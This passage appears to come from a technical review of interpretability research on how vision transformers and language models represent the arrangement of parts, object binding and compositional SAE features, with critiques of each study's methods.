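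A low score doesn't always mean that a network ignores arrangement. The pictures are generated paintings on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise some of them. SigLIP has probably seen many more paintings. Reporting how often each network got exactly one picture of a pair right would help to distinguish ignoring arrangement from failing to recognise the paintings.

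### Why adding up activations loses the arrangement

Researchers often summarise a feature by adding up or averaging its activation over all patches, as the residual replacement model does when it links features into circuits. If each patch's activations depend only on what is inside that patch, the total for feature i is

total = fᵢ(x₁) + fᵢ(x₂) + … + fᵢ(xₙ),

where xₖ is the activation vector of patch k. Rearranging the patches only changes the order of the terms. With four pieces and invented activations:

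| Piece | Fur | Dark edge | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for A, B, C, D (wolf) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total for C, A, D, B (elephant) | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No classifier that receives only these totals can label both animals correctly. Taking the highest activation instead of the sum doesn't help, because the maximum doesn't depend on order either.

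Real networks can avoid this problem. In a vision transformer, position information and attention make each patch's vector depend on where the patch is and what surrounds it. Rearranging the pieces also creates new joins, and a network could in principle use the patterns there. Doshi and colleagues argue against this explanation because BagNets can detect these patterns and still score close to chance. This is reasonable evidence, though BagNets are also weaker in general.

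DINOv2 divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. To find out how it uses their arrangement, the team changed one attention layer at a time so that each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, or only to patches further away. The class token could still attend to everything. In the middle layers, restricting attention to nearby patches changed the class token substantially and caused a large drop in the Configural Shape Score, while restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The same restrictions did less damage in early and late layers, and less in the ViT-B/16 trained on labels.

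Doshi and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 depends on long-range attention, but the two restrictions aren't equally severe. Limiting each patch's attention to patches within two horizontal or vertical steps leaves at most 13, including the patch itself, which removes about 95% of the patches. Blocking attention to those nearby patches removes only about 5%. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture would show how much of the damage comes from losing distant patches and how much from losing so many.

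The test also provides little evidence about parts in the ordinary sense, such as ears and trunks, because its pieces are squares cut from a painting. Doshi and colleagues say that they did not directly test how networks put parts together.

### Which patches belong to the same object

Suppose a street scene contains a red car and a blue van. A list with "red", "blue", "car" and "van" would fit a blue car and a red van equally well. A dictionary applied to each patch solves part of this problem, because "red" and "car" may be active on the same patch. But it doesn't show whether a wheel on one patch belongs to the same vehicle as a window on another. Cognitive scientists call grouping parts by object "object binding".

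Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to read from the activation vectors of two patches, x and y, whether they belong to the same object. Their most successful probe computes

score = (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

and converts the score into a probability. W₁ and W₂ shorten the two vectors before the probe takes their dot product. They are the same except for the signs of some rows.

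This probe multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other, whereas a linear probe only adds them. To see why that matters, suppose that one number in each vector is 1 on the first car in a photograph and −1 on the second:

| Two patches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the first car | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the second car | −2 | 1 |
| One on each car | 0 | −1 |

The product is positive exactly when the patches belong to the same car. No single threshold on the sum can separate the two cases, because the sum for patches from different cars lies between the two possible sums for patches from the same car. In DINOv2, the probe that multiplies clearly outperformed the linear one.

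The team trained its probes on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. In most pairs, the two patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Best accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 |
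| ViT-L trained on labels | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 |

For DINOv2-Large, the probe eliminated about 64% of the errors made by always answering "different". MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, has the same type of architecture but gave a much weaker result. The ability therefore seems to depend on how a network is trained.

A probe could separate a dog from a chair just by recognising kinds of object, so the team also tested probes that first assign each patch to a kind of object and then compare the kinds. These did worse, as did probes that assign each patch to an individual object. In a test picture with three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the cars, but later layers grouped them together. This is only one picture, but if the pattern is general, a dictionary trained on a late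 layer could miss information that the network used earlier.

### What happens when the grouping signal changes

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore took layer 18 of DINOv2 and changed the part of each patch's vector that their probe reads. In one experiment they shuffled this part between patches. In another they moved it towards its average for the whole object, using outlines drawn by people. They then retrained classifiers that label every patch and measured the classifiers' average IoU, the overlap score that Network Dissection also uses.

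| Change | IoU for kinds of object | IoU for individual objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% |
| Half shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% |
| All shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% |

Shuffling also raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.6182 to 0.6749. This suggests that the signal is useful for the task the network learned, but shuffling any large part of the vector between patches might raise the loss by a similar amount. Shuffling an equally large part that the probe doesn't read would be a better control than leaving the vector unchanged. The gains from the last two rows are weaker evidence, since the correct outlines gave the classifiers extra information. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between grouping and performance on such tasks.

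If the network uses the signal, it probably does so through attention, which also multiplies numbers from two patches. In the middle layers, patches attended somewhat more to patches that the probe assigned to the same object, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.20.

### Grouping weakens with distance

Most pairs of patches from one object are close together, so high accuracy could hide failures on distant pairs. In October 2026, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe recognises two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows. For objects that cover 32 to 64 patches in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probabilities were:

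| Distance in patches | Probability of "same object" |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 |
| 6–10 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.56 |
| 15–22 | 0.56 |
| 22–32 | 0.54 |

The curves for smaller and larger objects were similar. Singal describes them with

P(same) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it settles. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP. The probe hardly worked on MAE at all.

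The probe was least accurate on large objects because they contain more distant pairs of patches. Its accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. If a car fills most of a photograph, the probe will often fail to identify patches on the front and rear wheels as belonging to the same object.

Singal points out that some decline is expected because nearby patches look alike. The decline also appeared with three types of probe, which he takes as evidence that it comes from the network. But all three learned from the same kind of pairs, and if most of the same-object pairs were close together, the probes had fewer distant ones to learn from. Training on equal numbers of pairs at every distance would test whether this contributes to the decline.

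When two patches came from different objects, the probe also correctly separated them 12 to 13 percentage points less often if the objects belonged to the same class. Comparing the patches' vectors by cosine similarity produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The probe therefore seems to rely partly on whether two patches show the same kind of object, rather than the same object, which is a serious weakness when a photograph contains two cars.

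The probe grouped a patch on a part of a mug, such as the handle, with a patch on the rest of the mug about as often as it grouped two patches on the mug. This signal would help a network assign parts to the right object, but it doesn't mark the handle as a part.

### Whether a dictionary can contain a relation

Belonging to the same object is a relation between two patches, so it can't be an entry in a dictionary of single-patch features. The entries could still contain the information needed to work it out. In the example with two cars, one entry could be active where the number is 1 and another where it is −1. Two patches would belong to the same car if the same entry was active on both.

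Such entries could be hard to recognise. If the number distinguishes the first car from the second in one photograph and a cup from a plate in the next, the top-activating images will have no common theme. People would rate the entry as uninterpretable, although the network might depend on it. An SAE could also leave it out, since omitting a small part of the activation vector adds little to the reconstruction error.

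A researcher could test whether the active SAE entries contain the grouping information by replacing each patch's vector with its SAE reconstruction and running the same-object probe again. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the entries would contain the information. If it fell towards 72.6%, the information would be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Neither result would show how the network uses the information. Explaining that also requires describing how patches determine each other's attention weights, which current circuit-tracing methods usually treat as fixed.

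### Whether sets of features stay stable

A list of parts is easiest to use if adding something to the input adds entries to the list without changing the existing ones. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect its list to contain everything on the list for "shovel". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on language models, mainly Gemma 3 270M but also models with up to 27 billion weights.

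They gave the model sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the SAE features active on the word "shovel". They made 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, and computed

lost share = features active without the adjective but not with it / features active without it.

If five features are active on "shovel" and two of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", 40% of the features are lost. In the experiment, the share lost was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose as the team added more adjectives.

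In artificial data with known features, a sufficiently large SAE kept each component's features when the components were combined, so the loss is not inevitable with an SAE. Feature absorption could explain the loss if a "yellow shovel" entry had replaced the general one, but Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, gave similar results. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the network may have used some of the information and then dropped it.

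The measure counts a feature as lost even if its activation started barely above zero. Some losses may also be correct. For example, a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should be inactive once "yellow" comes between "a" and the noun. Weighting features by their activation would show how much of the representation changes.

Klotz and colleagues found a similar problem in vision using edited photographs, where features matched to unchanged attributes sometimes switched on or off. Both results suggest that a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the property is absent from the input.

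### Whether the effects of features add up

Even if the list stays the same, the features on it may not act independently. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this in the language models Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each input, they removed many different subsets of the 16 most active SAE features, left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, and measured the effect on six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

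The team then used two formulas to predict the effects of new subsets. The first added up an individual effect for each feature, and the second also included a term for each of the 120 possible pairs. The first formula's predictions ranked the subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised this to 0.996 and improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

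SAE features also did better than random rotations of the same 16 directions in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the individual effects of SAE features left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% for the rotated directions. This is evidence that the SAE's choice of directions is meaningful, though random rotations are easier to beat than the model's own neurons.

The high correlations are encouraging, but a formula that only adds can fit well even when two features depend on each other completely. Take the car feature with a threshold, which is active only when wheel and window are both present. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive formula gives:

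| Features kept | Car feature | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and window | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheel only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Window only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.1 |

The average squared error is 0.01, and the variance of the car feature is 0.03. The additive formula therefore explains two thirds of the variation, although neither part has any effect without the other. With 14 more features that act independently, the unexplained share could be tiny. To learn how a wheel and a window combine, a researcher has to look at that pair as well as the overall fit.

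Adding up individual effects worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its answers to 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects alone left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Steering may be harder to predict this way because it can push activations further from their usual values than removing features does.

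The two studies of language models are compatible. Bolik and colleagues found that changing the input changed the set of active features more than expected, while Ma and colleagues kept the input fixed and found that the features already active had mostly additive effects. A vision network could behave differently in both respects. Applying Ma and colleagues' method to a photograph of a car, with the score for "car" as the behaviour, would show which pairs of visual features depend on each other.

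### Features active away from the object

In DINOv2, the evidence for an object does not always lie on the object, although a list of parts suggests that it does. To find which of their 32,000 dictionary features matter most to a linear classifier for ImageNet's classes, Fel and colleagues multiplied each feature's average activation by the dot product of its direction with the classifier's weights for a class. This gives the feature's average contribution to the class score.

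For many classes, the most important features included one that was active across most of the picture but not on the object. Rabbits, foxes and cats each had such a feature among their top three. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. When the team hid the rabbit, the rabbit feature became inactive across the background too, so it seems to signal that there is a rabbit elsewhere in the picture rather than just detect background.

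Someone who looked only at where the feature is active would conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the surrounding grass. Hiding parts of the picture reveals the mistake, as tracing did for the CLIP features that Han and colleagues studied.

The importance score has a bias that may favour the "Elsewhere" features. A feature that activates at 0.5 on 200 patches has the same total as one that activates at 10 on ten patches, so weak activity across the background can count as much as strong activity on the ears. The "Elsewhere" features do contribute to the score, but the classifier might still recognise the rabbit without them. Removing them and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the classifier depends on them.

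These features make it harder to explain recognition from a list of parts, because the list for a rabbit includes an important entry that isn't part of the rabbit.

### A hierarchy of kinds

SAE features in DINOv2 form one kind of hierarchy. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the class token in each of the network's 40 layers. They then compared the features with ImageNet's categories, using the coverage measure described earlier. In the early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, about 12% of the classes in the narrowest category that contains them all.

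Features that covered whole categories became more common in later layers, although the paper's discussion contradicts this result by describing early layers as better aligned with the hierarchy. The study covers only one network. Its hierarchy consists of kinds rather than parts, so the study doesn't show how the network combines a fin, a tail and a smooth back to recognise a whale.

### Whether later features already contain the arrangement

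Defenders of feature dictionaries have a good reply to the anagram argument. Adding up activations loses the arrangement only if each feature depends on a single patch. In later layers, attention has already combined information from the whole picture, so one feature could respond to wheels below windows but not to windows below wheels. A list of such features would include the arrangement. The car neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a small example of a feature that depends on how parts are arranged.

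Doshi and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They compared pictures of different animals made from the same pieces with pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained on captions, sharing pieces made two pictures more similar. Showing the same animal began to matter just after the middle of the network, and sharing pieces made no difference in the last layers. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than shared category through the last layer.

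The last layers of EVA-CLIP must therefore contain information that depends on arrangement. But this result concerns whole activation vectors, so it doesn't show that the information is in individual features that a dictionary would find.

Another possibility is to add each part's location to the list. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025), a set of artificial images of characters made of lines, lets researchers test how well this works. In one task, networks received an unordered list of the lines, each with its pose, which includes properties such as position, size and rotation. They had to infer which characters the lines formed and the pose of each character.

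A network built from attention layers, with no information about the order of the list, did this very well when it had at least two layers. Its error was then less than a tenth of any other design's. One layer wasn't enough, even at double the width. An unordered list can therefore be enough if it includes each part's pose and the network has at least two steps to compare the parts. The task is much simpler than recognising photographs, and the networks were trained specifically for it, so the result shows what is possible rather than what DINOv2 does.

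A typical dictionary gives less information than these lists. The patches where the wheel entry is active show roughly where a wheel is, but the dictionary gives the wheel's size and angle only if other entries represent them. Two wheels on neighbouring patches may also look like one.

If a late entry for "wolf" already encodes how the parts are arranged, listing it does little more than repeat the label. The explanation of how the network recognizes the wolf has to come from the connections between earlier features and this one. An entry for "car" could also be a composite that the sparsity penalty produced.

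Visual anagrams would make a good test of whether dictionary features encode arrangement. A researcher could train SAEs on several layers of SigLIP, choose features using some anagram pairs, and test them on others. A feature that depends on arrangement should respond to wolves made from new pieces and stay inactive when the same pieces form an elephant. Suppressing the feature should lower the score for "wolf", and restricting long-range attention in earlier layers should weaken the feature's response. Running the same tests on the MLPs' neurons would show whether the dictionary adds anything beyond what the neurons provide.

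A feature could pass these tests by encoding only the final label, so a second set of pictures should vary the arrangement of recognisable parts. One could take drawings of cars and move the wheels above the windows, spread the parts out, or swap wheels between cars. The most informative feature would respond to wheels below windows in many kinds of vehicle, including some that the network doesn't label as cars.
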